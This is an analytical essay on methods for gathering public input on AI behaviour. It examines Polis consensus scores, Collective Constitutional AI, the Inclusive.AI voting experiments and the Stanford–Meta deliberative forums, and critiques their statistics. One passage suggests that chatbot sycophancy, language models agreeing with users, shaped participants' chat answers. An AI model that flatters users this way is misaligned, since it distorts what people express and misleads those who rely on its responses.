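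A statement with 70% support in every group scores about 0.49 if there are two groups and 0.17 if there are five, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups aren't comparable. A pass counts as a vote without agreement, so someone who passes because she doesn't understand a statement lowers its score as much as someone who opposes it.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with the same total number of supporters, a statement can score higher when its support is concentrated in the smaller group. Suppose there are groups of 70 and 30 people, and two statements have 60 supporters each. If 60% of each group agrees with the first statement, its score without the added numbers is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If everyone in the small group but only 30 of the 70 people in the large group agree with the second, its score is 0.43. An organiser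 may welcome this if the small group is underserved, but it is odd to call the second statement a better consensus when most of the large group doesn't support it. Remesh, the software behind Global Dialogues, uses the lowest level of support in any group, so it would score the first statement higher, at 0.60 to 0.43.

The score also depends on how the software divides people. Blair and colleagues applied it to ballots from the 2007 French presidential election on which 2,836 voters marked every candidate they approved of. François Bayrou, a centrist with 47% approval, came 11th out of 12. They propose averaging over many divisions instead. For each of the other candidates, they split voters into those who approved of that candidate and those who didn't, and measured Bayrou's support on both sides. Both versions of their averaged score ranked him first.

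They also hid some of the votes, because Polis users typically vote on only a fraction of the statements. The group-aware ranking became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half the votes remained, while the alternatives stayed reliable. In the Polis datasets they looked at, the median share of possible votes cast was 15.5%. The simulation is probably harsher than real use, because at that rate a French voter would have rated only about two of the 12 candidates, while Polis users often vote on far more than two statements.

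A more basic problem for underserved people is that opinion groups needn't match any social group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines them as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other. Suppose 100 participants, ten of them blind, are split into two opinion groups of 50, with five blind people in each. If all the blind participants oppose a statement and everyone else supports it, the score is 46/52 × 46/52, or 0.78, which looks like strong consensus. To find out whether blind and sighted people agree, organisers have to ask participants whether they are blind and compare the two groups directly. Remesh's rule, applied to those two groups, would give the statement zero.

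Developers have used group-aware consensus to choose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes a project by the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. About 1,000 American adults wrote and voted on rules, and Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The researchers kept statements with a group-aware consensus score above 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% support in each group if both supported the statement equally. They chose this threshold to make the public's list comparable to Anthropic's existing list, with 95 distinct ideas in each, so a statement just below the threshold wasn't necessarily divisive.

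### How much variation lies between countries

When a forum covers several countries, researchers can work out how much of the disagreement is between countries and how much is among people in the same one:

Share between countries = variance between country averages / (variance between country averages + variance within countries)

Suppose equally large samples from four countries average 5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7 on a 0 to 10 scale. The variance of those averages is 0.625. If answers within each country have a standard deviation of 2.5, the variance within countries is 6.25. Differences between countries therefore account for 0.625/6.875, or about 9%, of the total variance.

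91% of the variation is among people in the same country, so a developer could infer little about a person's opinion from where that person lives. The country differences still matter, because the averages range from neutral to clearly favourable and countries could reach opposite decisions by majority vote. Researchers should report the gaps between country averages in points, as well as the share of variation that lies between countries. If deliberation reduced the variance within countries from 6.25 to 4 without changing the averages, that share would rise from 9% to 14%.

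Small samples exaggerate the share of variance that lies between countries. With 16 people per country, roughly the average in the ninth round of Global Dialogues, the countries' mean answers would differ by chance alone. The formula would give a share of about 6% even if the countries were identical, unless researchers subtracted the variation expected from chance. Inconsistent answers make the share look smaller because they add to the variance within countries.

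Even a real difference between samples from two regions may have a cause other than region. If one country's sample is mostly graduates and the other's isn't, education might explain the gap. Researchers can compare people of similar age, education and experience with AI, but only if they measured those characteristics and the samples overlap on them. A study of only Nigerian graduates and American school leavers couldn't separate the effect of nationality from that of education.

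### Response styles and translation

People can also use the same rating scale differently. Some tend to agree with any survey statement, some prefer the ends of the scale, and others avoid them. If one of these response styles is more common in one country than in another, the two populations will appear to differ even if they hold the same views.

Asking a question in both directions can expose a tendency to agree. Suppose people in two countries are neutral about letting an image generator use personal data, which is a 5 on the scale, but people in one country rate their agreement with any statement one point too high. They will give an average of 6 to both "the generator should use personal data" and "the generator should not use personal data". Reversing the second rating turns it into 4, and the average of 6 and 4 is 5, the true value. This doesn't help with people who favour the ends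 of the scale, but researchers can ask them to choose between options instead of giving a rating.

Measures of change are less affected by differences in how people use rating scales. If someone adds a point to every answer both before and after deliberating, the extra point cancels out. A study might therefore measure the effect of deliberation in two countries quite well while getting the difference between their opinions wrong.

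Translation can change the question. The English prompt "A nurse helping a CEO" doesn't specify anyone's gender. A Spanish translator will normally have to choose between *enfermera*, a female nurse, and *enfermero*, a male one. Turkish has no grammatical gender, so the translator can leave the nurse's gender unspecified. If Turkish participants wanted more variety in the pictures than Spanish participants did, this might be because the Spanish prompt had already specified a woman.

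The usual check, back-translation, would miss this. A second translator turns the Spanish version back into English so the organisers can compare it with the original, but both *enfermera* and *enfermero* would come back as "nurse". It would be better to ask a few Spanish speakers to explain the question in their own words, or to randomly assign bilingual people to one of the two versions. Researchers can also compare how answers to different questions are correlated in each version. If people who value variety in pictures of engineers also value it in pictures of nurses in every version except the Spanish one, the wording is a likely cause.

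### Statements too vague to reject

Even a well-translated statement can produce false agreement if it is vague, because people may support the same words while wanting different things. *Community Models*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), describes helping groups, including journalists in Sri Lanka and online influencers in Nigeria, write rules for their own chatbots. CIP found that people easily agree on ideas like "be fair" or "be respectful", but find it much harder to define what these mean for an AI's behaviour.

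The American project had a similar result. Under its final list of principles, the model should prefer the response that is "most fair and impartial" and the one with "the most good qualities". The statements that Huang and colleagues list as failing for lack of consensus include one that puts the common good above individual rights and another that puts individual liberty above collective welfare. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off, so high agreement was normal. Some of that agreement was probably real, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot that encourages violence. But the groups split when a statement made people choose between two things they might value.

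"AI should be fair" can be tested against the nurse and the CEO. In this invented example, two opinion groups of 100 first vote on the general statement, and then each person chooses how the image generator should handle the prompt:

| | Group A | Group B | Group-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be fair | 96 | 94 | 0.89 |
| Vary the people in the pictures | 70 | 25 | 0.18 |
| Mirror the actual workforce | 20 | 60 | 0.12 |
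| Guess from the user's personal data | 10 | 15 | 0.02 |

The scores for the three options are low partly because each person could pick only one. Even so, none has a majority in both groups. Everyone could consider their own choice fair. Most of Group A might think fairness means showing men and women equally often in each job, while most of Group B might think it means not misrepresenting who does the work. A developer who saw only the first row would believe the public had settled the matter, but would still have to decide what to draw.

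Organisers can screen out such statements by asking whether anyone would defend the opposite. A call for fair AI fails this test because nobody would defend unfair AI, whereas plenty of people would defend either side of the choice between varied pictures and realistic ones. In CIP's third example, a group of people returning to society after long prison sentences wanted their chatbot to recommend legal counsel before contact with a parole officer. This rule passes the test because a parole department might well object to it.

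A single concrete case can mislead, because people may not apply the same principle to other cases. Someone who wants varied pictures of nurses might still want a picture of an 18th-century warship to show a historically accurate crew. Before concluding that two groups share a principle, organisers should therefore ask about several requests, including some where they expect people to reject it.

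## A randomised trial of voting rules with Global South and blind participants

The Inclusive.AI experiment used only the nurse and CEO case and ended with a vote on how DALL·E should handle such prompts. Sharma and colleagues published the full results in March 2026. They tested four voting procedures, first with 102 people from Global South countries and then with 75 blind people in the United States. They conclude that participants found quadratic voting with equal numbers of tokens especially fair and democratic, and that the two groups converged on how to improve the model.

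### From a chat to a vote

Participants signed up on a website and saw a DALL·E image of a nurse helping a CEO. An AI agent asked whether they would want the image "presented in a different way" (yes, no or maybe) and followed up with questions about what they wanted. They then moved to a discussion forum, where anyone unsure how to begin could pick a topic the researchers had prepared after a pilot with 56 people. Finally, participants voted on a proposal called "Update Current AI Model" and filled in a questionnaire about the process.

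The ballot had four options:

1. Use the current model as it is.
2. Use additional information about the user.
3. Track the user's preferences and apply them.
4. Add specific flags or tags to requests.

Under option 4, someone who wanted a male nurse could presumably mark that in the request. Options 2 and 3 overlap, since both rely on data about the user. Sharma and colleagues derived the ballot from participants' chats and discussions, but participants couldn't add proposals. This mattered because people in the discussions asked for several pictures to choose from, which the ballot didn't offer.

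It is unclear how much people deliberated. Sharma and colleagues write that everyone took part in the forum, but they list only the introduction to the topic and the vote as mandatory phases. In their earlier report, they describe participants as "free to engage" in the discussion. They don't give the number of posts per person. The study took about an hour, including the chat, the vote and the questionnaires, so some people may have barely talked to anyone.

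### What the blockchain did

In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members vote with digital tokens under rules written into smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single member can secretly alter. The program can carry out a decision automatically, for instance by releasing money once a proposal passes.

The idea dates from the mid-2010s. An early example, called The DAO, was a venture capital fund whose investors voted on which projects to finance. As Sharma and colleagues recount, attackers soon stole $50 million in cryptocurrency from it. DAOs spread anyway, and by 2023 there were more than 13,000. Many give one vote per token, so a few wealthy members, known as whales, can outvote everyone else.

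Inclusive.AI created a blockchain wallet for each participant at sign-up, and a smart contract put voting tokens in it. Participants voted through Snapshot, a service that many DAOs use. Each vote carried a digital signature, which makes tampering easier to detect.

Every arm of the experiment used this system, so the results can't show whether a DAO works better than an ordinary web poll. The vote also lacked a smart contract's most distinctive feature, automatic execution. If a proposal passed, OpenAI would still have had to decide to change DALL·E. One blind participant was sceptical that developers "will do the right thing", given commercial pressure and the work involved in meeting disabled people's needs.

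### Ranked and quadratic voting

The experiment varied two features, the voting rule and the distribution of tokens, and tested all four combinations.

In what Sharma and colleagues call ranked voting, participants divided their tokens among the options, and each token counted as one vote. Sharma and colleagues also call this rule "weighted voting", which describes it better because nobody had to put the options in order. In quadratic voting, the number of votes is the square root of the tokens spent on an option. Four tokens give two votes and 100 tokens give ten, so each additional vote takes more tokens than the last.

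The tokens were either equal for everyone or split 20/80, which means that a fifth of the participants held four fifths of the tokens. Suppose ten voters share 1,000 tokens this way and each spends everything on one option:

| | Tokens each | Votes each, ranked | Votes each, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large holders | 400 | 400 | 20 |
| Eight small holders | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Large holders' share of all votes | | 80% | 50% |

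Quadratic voting reduces the large holders' share of voting power from 80% to 50%. They make up only a fifth of the voters, so the inequality is smaller but remains.

The rule also has weaknesses. A large holder who secretly split 400 tokens evenly across 16 accounts would cast 80 votes instead of 20, which helps explain why the researchers worry about fake accounts. Large holders could also pay others to vote for them, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier report that a black market in votes is hard to suppress.

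The researchers also chose quadratic voting to help minorities who care strongly about an issue. Sharma wanted to balance "majority rule and minority protection", according to *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, a news article from her university, Penn State. But when everyone has the same number of tokens and there is only one ballot, quadratic voting can give such a minority less influence than ranked voting does. In this made-up example, seven voters have mild preferences, three care only about flags, and each has 100 tokens.

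| Option | Tokens from each of the seven | Tokens from each of the three | Total votes, ranked | Total votes, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 32 | 0 | 224 | 39.6 |
| User information | 32 | 0 | 224 | 39.6 |
| Track preferences | 36 | 0 | 252 | 42 |
| Flags | 0 | 100 | 300 | 30 |

The option backed by the three keen voters wins under ranked voting but comes last under quadratic voting. Under quadratic voting, the votes a person gives an option equal the square root of the credits they put on it, so these voters get fewer votes in total by putting all their credits on one option than they would by spreading them.

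Quadratic voting protects minorities better when people must spread a budget over many proposals. If each person's 100 tokens had to cover ten proposals, the seven might spend 10 on each, which would give them about 22 votes in total per proposal. Three people who saved all their tokens for the proposal they cared about would have 30. Inclusive.AI had only one proposal, so participants had no reason to save tokens.

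None of the four arms used one person, one vote. Neither round contained a marginalised group that a more powerful majority could outvote, since blind people voted with other blind people and Global South participants with one another. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless write that quadratic voting gave marginalised voices significantly more influence than "a traditional one-person-one-vote system".

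The same problem affects the 20/80 split. The researchers present unequal tokens as a possible way to give more power to those who depend most on a feature, such as blind users of a tool for visual impairment. But every participant in the second round was blind, and the extra tokens went to a fifth of them as "early adopters", so the round tested how people react to unequal power within their own group. Testing the effect of giving blind people extra tokens would require sighted voters too.

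### How people split their tokens

These are the average percentages of their tokens that participants put on each option:

| Group and procedure | People | Current model | User information | Track preferences | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South, quadratic, equal | 26 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 26 |
| Global South, quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9 | 15 | 34 | 26 |
| Global South, ranked, equal | 27 | 15 | 25 | 32 | 21 |
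| Global South, ranked, 20/80 | 25 | 11 | 28 | 30 | 23 |
| Blind US, quadratic, equal | 20 | 12 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| Blind US, quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 11 | 21 | 32 | 34 |
| Blind US, ranked, equal | 18 | 5 | 18 | 36 | 41 |
| Blind US, ranked, 20/80 | 18 | 11 | 28 | 38 | 22 |

Few participants wanted to keep the model as it was. That option never got more than 16% in either group, under any procedure.

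Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of the voting rule with a multivariate analysis of variance, which compared all four percentages at once. The resulting statistic, Pillai's trace, runs from 0 to 1 here and is higher when two groups are easier to tell apart by how they split their tokens. Among Global South participants, the trace for the voting rule was 0.110 (p = 0.022), and quadratic voters gave about 11 percentage points less to the use of additional user information. Among blind participants, the trace was 0.058 (p = 0.37), and the difference on that option was under two points.

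This doesn't establish that the rule affects Global South participants but not blind ones. The 95% interval for the difference between the two effects, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about −20 to +1 points, so the effects could be the same.

About half of the 11 points didn't go to any other option. In the Global South round, the average percentages add up to about 87% under quadratic voting and 93% under ranked voting. People may have left tokens unspent, or the researchers may have counted some non-voters as zeros. Either way, part of the difference between the two groups is in how many tokens they used, which could reflect confusion about an unfamiliar rule.

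The token distribution had no significant association with how people split their tokens in either round (p = 0.63 and p = 0.40). A further analysis allowed the effect of the distribution to depend on the voting rule. From this, Sharma and colleagues write that the distribution "significantly affects" the outcome among blind participants, but the p-value was 0.08, above the usual 5% threshold. With the coding they describe, that p-value compares only the 18 blind people who had ranked voting and equal tokens with the 18 who had ranked voting and unequal tokens. They suggest that the distribution matters more under ranked voting, but their test of that interaction gave p = 0.22.

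These tests concern how individuals divided their tokens, not which option won. The averages count everyone equally, whereas the official result gave more weight to people with more tokens. In a 20/80 arm of 24 people, about five would have held 80% of the tokens and could have decided a ranked vote by themselves. Sharma and colleagues reported that different procedures produced different winners, but that could easily happen because different people received the extra tokens. In the averages, preference tracking came first in all four Global South arms, and flags came first in three of the four blind arms.

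Each arm also had its own subforum, so one persuasive post about personal data could have swayed a whole arm and looked like an effect of the voting rule. In the Global South round, both quadratic subforums gave less support to using additional information than both ranked ones did, which is mildly reassuring. But even if the rule made no difference, the two quadratic subforums would have a one in three chance of being the top two or the bottom two on any given option. Several subforums per arm would have made the result much more convincing.

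### How democratic the process felt

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the experience an average of 6.23 for being enjoyable or meaningful. They averaged 6.14 for confidence that their contributions would be used appropriately and 5.80 for trust that the process could determine what the public agrees on. They were less able to judge whether anyone would use their contributions than whether they had enjoyed taking part, since OpenAI had said that the results of its grants would not be binding.

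The researchers then compared ratings across the arms. They had 23 outcomes, all on a scale from 1 to 5. Thirteen were single statements about the process, for example that the voting method was fair. The other ten were scales adapted from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that measures how democratic countries are. Positive numbers in this table should mean higher ratings under quadratic voting:

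| Rating | Quadratic compared with ranked | p |
|---|---|---|
| The voting method was fair | +0.39 | 0.037 |
| Political equality | +0.26 | 0.058 |
| Good at maintaining order | −0.33 | 0.031 |
| Participatory democracy | −0.22 | 0.044 |
| Liberal democracy | −0.21 | 0.059 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | −0.21 | 0.081 |
| Civil liberties | −0.20 | 0.022 |

Participants rated quadratic voting as fairer but scored it lower on several other measures of democracy. Sharma and colleagues report the lower scores, but their conclusions emphasise fairness and equality.

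They also interpret the negative number for maintaining order as a higher rating for quadratic voting, but under the coding they describe for their other analyses, it should mean a lower one. Similarly, they report that equal tokens, compared with the 20/80 split, made the process seem more decisive (−0.43, p < 0.001) and better at maintaining order (−0.31, p = 0.046), although both numbers are negative. Yet they also report that equal tokens raised ratings of electoral democracy (+0.28, p = 0.001) and reduced the expectation of surprising outcomes (−0.97, p < 0.001), which treats positive numbers as higher ratings and negative numbers as lower ones.

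The wording of the questions may explain one of these contradictions. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), a preprint about a later study on the same platform, includes a questionnaire with the statement that the process was "indecisive". If the first study used that wording, a negative number would mean that people found the process more decisive. However, the earlier report on the first study gives the statement as "decisive". Both documents word the statement about order positively, so the wording can't explain those two results. Either the researchers misread the numbers or they reversed the scale without mentioning it.

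The number of outcomes is a bigger problem. With 23 outcomes, about one would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Four passed it for the voting rule, but answers from the same people tend to be correlated, so a cluster of chance results is possible. The article mentions no correction for this. The Bonferroni correction, which is simple and strict, divides the threshold by the number of outcomes, lowering it to about 0.002. None of the differences between quadratic and ranked voting meets that threshold. Three differences between equal and unequal tokens do, those for decisiveness, surprising outcomes and electoral democracy.

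Two interactions provide the best evidence for combining quadratic voting with equal tokens. When people rated whether the voting method gave them a meaningful voice, quadratic voting's advantage was 0.62 points larger with equal tokens than with unequal ones (p = 0.003). For deliberative democracy, it was 0.60 points larger (p = 0.033). The first result narrowly misses the stricter threshold. It is promising and worth replicating, but too weak to justify recommending a voting rule to a developer.

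Participants' dislike of the 20/80 split is much easier to believe. Four fifths of the people in those arms held few tokens, and most people would object to that. Sharma and colleagues don't report the other fifth's ratings separately, so we can't tell whether they objected too.

Some of the V-Dem scales also fit the experiment badly. For example, a single ballot on a website involves no judicial constraints on an executive. In the later questionnaire, the liberal democracy scale includes a statement that AI models will operate without interference from their developers, and the participatory democracy scale covers opportunities to influence updates "beyond just voting". Using a square root to count votes has little to do with either. If participants answered the same questions in the first study, their lower scores for quadratic voting probably reflect noise or general annoyance with a harder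 rule.

### What the two groups wanted

Sharma and colleagues also coded the chats and forum discussions for themes. Neither group opposed stereotypes outright. One American thought it made sense to show the nurse as a woman because 86% of nurses are women, and a Global South participant said nearly all the nurses in their own country were women. People in both groups wanted to customise the pictures themselves, but some worried that tailoring pictures to each user would narrow people's exposure to other cultures, and others worried that it would invade their privacy.

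The researchers report that Global South participants accepted a "middle ground", with some variety in the pictures but not enough to confuse the user, and tolerated results that weren't entirely accurate. Americans wanted the AI to be accurate or to be open about its inaccuracies. Global South participants also cared about whether a picture was socially appropriate. One found it strange that the nurse stood so close to the CEO, and thought it would look more normal if the CEO were a patient. Sharma and colleagues write that such norms "were not present" among the Americans.

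Both differences could have more to do with sight than with region, because all the American participants were blind. A sighted person can see when a picture is slightly wrong, but a blind person relying on a description can't easily check it, and so has good reason to want it either accurate or clearly marked as unreliable. A blind participant would also know how close the nurse stood only if the description mentioned it. The two groups took part in separate rounds, so any change in the procedure or the news between rounds could have mattered too. Adding sighted Americans and blind people in, say, India would let researchers separate the effects of region and sight.

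The difference over social appropriateness is also doubtful because the table of themes in Sharma and colleagues' earlier report lists "Appropriateness in a social context" for the Global South and "Appropriateness" for the United States. The American theme may have been about something else, but the table doesn't fit well with the claim that Americans had no such concern. The table has 12 themes for the Global South and eight for the United States. Four are the same in both lists, including control over customisation and the balanced treatment of stereotypes. The researchers don't report how many people raised each theme or how well the coders agreed.

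In the discussion section of the 2026 article, Sharma and colleagues turn the difference over accuracy into a disagreement about female nurses. They write that Americans were less tolerant of images of a nurse as a woman, which Global South participants considered accurate. But the American they quote on this point used a statistic to defend showing the nurse as a woman, and a low tolerance for inaccurate pictures might even lead someone to favour a female nurse. The quotations also need some care, because the two reports word some of the same participants' remarks noticeably differently.

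The claim of convergence is limited to shared themes. The two groups never met, and the researchers don't report a measure of their views before the discussion that would show whether they moved closer. The votes are better evidence of agreement than the themes. Averaged over all four procedures, the two groups split their tokens in similar ways:

| Option | Global South | Blind US |
|---|---|---|
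| Current model | 13% | 10% |
| User information | 21% | 22% |
| Track preferences | 32% | 34% |
| Flags | 24% | 33% |
| Not allocated | 10% | 2% |

The only clear gap is for flags, at about nine points (95% interval roughly 3 to 14), and it exists partly because Global South participants left more tokens unallocated. So the two groups probably wanted similar things from this menu. Everyone had access to the forum and nobody voted before using it, so the votes can't show whether deliberation contributed to this similarity, and a simple poll might have produced the same percentages.

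Sharma and colleagues also observe that people expressed scattered views when they talked to the AI, and more considered, often conflicting ones when they talked to each other. They suspect the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. This is plausible, but the chat always came first, so people had already thought about the question by the time they reached the forum. The researchers support their observation with a plot of messages grouped by similarity, but its caption describes only messages to the AI. A proper comparison would include the forum messages on the same plot and have half the participants start in the forum.

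### How many people took part, and where

Accounts of the experiment differ on the number of participants. The earlier report gives 183, with 102 in the first round and 81 in the second. The 2026 article gives 177, with 75 in the second round, and doesn't explain why it counts six fewer blind people. University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, the project's web page, gives 235 users. That figure probably includes the 56 people from the pilot, though adding them to the other totals gives 239 or 233.

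Some of the article's percentages don't match its stated total of 177 participants. The percentages for age, gender and party affiliation fit a total of 184. The satisfaction percentages fit 138, although the text presents them as coming from all 177. If 39 people skipped these questions, the high ratings leave out more than a fifth of the participants, perhaps including the least satisfied.

The comparisons of perceived democracy have the same numbers in both reports, apart from one p-value, even though six people had left the sample. The simplest explanation is that the researchers didn't recalculate them. Removing six people probably wouldn't change the results much, but several are close enough to the 5% threshold that they could cross it.

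The article's introduction calls all 177 participants "US internet users", but Penn State describes them as coming "from around the world". The introduction's wording may come from the team's next study, whose report has a nearly identical sentence that correctly refers to "114 US internet users".

### The political-video study

In 2025 the team published a second experiment on the same platform. *Aligning AI with Public Values*, by Sharma, Potter and colleagues, asked how an AI model should describe political videos. The 114 participants were US residents recruited online through CloudResearch and paid $30 each. They weren't an underserved group, but the study is useful here because it tested the same four voting procedures with different people and a different topic.

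The researchers first interviewed ten journalists and media experts, whom they found through personal connections. The experts helped them decide what kind of video to use, and the team chose a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants read GPT-4's description of the clip, told an AI agent whether they found it useful, discussed it in a group and voted. After a pilot, the researchers added suggested topics because people had struggled to start a discussion. They also replaced technical ballot options from the pilot, such as "Advanced Modality Integration Technique", with plainer ones.

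| Procedure | People | Current model | More specific facts | User feedback loop | Speakers' emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked, equal | 27 | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| Ranked, 20/80 | 28 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

More specific facts came first and the analysis of emotions second under every procedure. The abstract claims that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes", but the paper doesn't report a test of whether the rule changed how people split their tokens. Sharma and colleagues also argue that the early adopters' extra power narrowed the gap between the feedback loop and the analysis of emotions. These averages can't show that, because they again count everyone equally, however many tokens they held. The gap shrank by about two points under quadratic voting and five under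 ranked voting. With no more than 30 people in each arm, chance could easily explain both changes.

The ratings don't replicate the first experiment well. Average satisfaction was highest for quadratic voting with unequal tokens (4.17 out of 5) and lowest for quadratic voting with equal tokens (3.89), which had been the favourite in the first study. The team also reports that quadratic voting strengthened perceptions of liberal democracy, which it had seemed to weaken earlier. People may judge the same rule differently when the topic is a presidential debate, but the reversals also make it more likely that some of the original differences were noise. The finding that equal tokens make people feel more equal replicated better, with an increase of 0.81 points this time (p < 0.001).

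Republicans supported adding facts less than Democrats did (p = 0.084) and supported the feedback loop more (p = 0.054). Sharma and colleagues present these differences as a finding, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the sample included only about 25 Republicans.

They also contrast the journalists, who felt the AI's description lacked the debate's drama, conflict and storytelling, with a public that wanted facts and neutrality. The contrast is weaker than it sounds. Participants put between 24% and 31% of their tokens on the analysis of emotions, and speakers' emotions came up as a theme in both their chats with the AI and their group discussions. The journalists answered questions about how they would report on the video but never voted on the four options, so they might have chosen more facts too.

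## What deliberations and dialogues across countries have found

Inclusive.AI compared people from a mix of Global South countries with blind Americans, so it couldn't show how one country differs from another. The forums that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs with Meta are better suited to comparing countries because each country has its own sample and everyone in a forum considers the same proposals. Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's recurring survey, covers far more countries but includes far fewer people from each.

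### Five countries on AI agents

In October 2024, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey deliberated about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answer questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* lists two guiding questions: how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences, and how agents and users should interact. Participants deliberated separately in each country, and a control group answered the surveys without deliberating.

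Participants read background material and a list of benefits and drawbacks before discussing 19 proposals. They alternated between small groups and plenary sessions, where experts answered the groups' questions. According to Stanford CDDRL, they preferred to choose actively whether an agent remembers their past behaviour, rather than rely on a default setting or a single request for permission. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions, to be open about the tasks they complete, and to tell users when the agents are picking up emotional cues. Participants were more willing to let an agent help with a real-life relationship if the other person knew about it.

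Participants also preferred agents that suit the user's culture or region to standardised ones, and they favoured human-like agents that respond to emotion. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab writes that participants supported agents remembering earlier conversations "especially if" transparency and user controls are in place, while Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports support "as long as" they are. Meta's wording is stricter because it makes the safeguards a condition, whereas under Stanford's, an agent that remembers people without asking might still have some public backing.

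These summaries describe what participants preferred overall, but they don't give average scores for each proposal before and after deliberation or identify any proposals on which the five countries disagreed. The overall result could therefore hide differences between countries. If 70% of participants in each of four countries supported a proposal and 30% did in the fifth, average support across equal samples would still be 62%.

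### Optimism about AI in nine countries

There are figures for each country on how people feel about AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) combined three questions, on whether AI has a positive impact on participants' everyday life, work environment and personal life, and compared the results of forums held over three years:

| Year | Country | Positive before | Positive after | Change in points |
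|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
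| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

Countries differ widely, but the differences don't divide neatly between the Global North and Global South. South Africans were slightly less positive than Spaniards before deliberating, and closer to Germans than to Nigerians afterward. A developer who treated the five countries from 2024 as one region would badly misjudge South Africa.

South Africa is also the only country where opinion hardly moved. If the five samples were about equal in size, each had about 177 people. The margin of error on each country's change is then roughly six points, assuming that answers before and after deliberation correlate at 0.6. South Africans' true change was therefore probably smaller than Nigerians', though weighting and group discussion both widen the margin. The contrast is also weaker evidence because South Africa was singled out after looking at all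 five countries.

The American figures show why results from different years are hard to compare. The share of the American sample who were positive before deliberation fell almost 12 points, from 49.8% in 2023 to 38.2% in 2025. (For the post-deliberation shares, the lab reports a fall of 9.7 points, but its own numbers give 7.2.) Some of the gap between Germany in 2023 and India in 2024 could therefore come from the difference in year. The forums also covered different subjects, with chatbots in 2023, agents in 2024, and advanced AI and wearable devices in 2025.

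The percentage rose every time, so deliberation may make people like AI more, but the lab doesn't subtract the change in the control groups from these figures. Optimism about AI is also different from a view about how it should behave, so a Nigerian who is delighted with AI may still insist that an agent ask before it remembers anything about her.

### The 2023 forum on chatbots

The earlier forum in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States covered 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users. Participants considered whether a chatbot should tell people it is a bot, draw on their past conversations, discuss subjects that some find offensive, or serve as a romantic partner. The control group had 1,108 people.

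Chang and colleagues also asked participants whether they agreed with claims about AI. Brazilians had the most positive view of AI overall, but only about half agreed that chatbots save companies a lot of time by automating tasks, compared with more than 70% in each of the other three countries. The claim with the most support in Brazil was that chatbots help people become more creative. So Brazilians and Germans who call AI beneficial may have different benefits in mind.

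People became both more positive about AI and more aware of its faults. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by over 11 points in Spain and the United States, and by three or four points in Brazil and Germany, which suggests that the briefing did not simply promote AI. Agreement that chatbots will make students lose their ability to think critically fell by 7.1 points in Brazil and hardly at all in the United States.

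In the 2023 forum, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI rose in all four countries, by between 0.1 points (Brazil) and 10.6 points (Spain). In the five-country forum in 2024, it fell, according to Stanford CDDRL's account. People in different regions may respond differently to deliberation, but the second forum was also about AI agents, used different briefing material and took place a year later. Running both sets of material in one country would show whether the briefing caused the difference.

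Chang and colleagues report that the views of people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved closer together. For example, non-users had initially been much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. Some of the narrowing may have come from using chatbots rather than discussing them. Between the two surveys, the proportion of Americans who had tried ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, and the proportion in the other countries rose by 7 to 12 points.

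### Whether people really changed their minds

The January 2026 analysis by Goyal and colleagues covers the forums of 2022 and 2023 but not the five-country forum of 2024. Opinion mixing, the extent to which participants changed places relative to one another, was greater among deliberators than in the control group on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023.

Deliberators with extreme views also softened them slightly more than the control group did. Goyal and colleagues measured this by how strongly a high first answer predicted a move down and a low first answer predicted a move up. Two random answers would score about 0.71, so some of the apparent softening is noise. In 2023 the median was 0.56 for deliberators and 0.53 for the control group. In 2022 the figures were 0.59 and 0.58, too close to matter much.

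Careless answers after a long weekend could produce both patterns, since people who answer carelessly will shift position relative to others and drift away from the extremes. But careless answers would usually also spread opinions out. In 2023, opinions converged more among deliberators than in the control group, so tiredness or confusion is unlikely to be the main explanation for that year's results. That explanation is harder to rule out for 2022, because disagreement typically fell less among deliberators than in the control group.

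Changes in disagreement also varied much more from question to question among people who deliberated than in the control group, who simply answered twice. In 2022, the standard deviation of the changes in variance was 10.1 percentage points among deliberators and 3.4 in the control group. An organiser therefore can't predict from one subject whether people will converge on the next. The paper's tests for these comparisons treat each question as independent evidence, although the same people answered all of them, so its very small p-values overstate the certainty.

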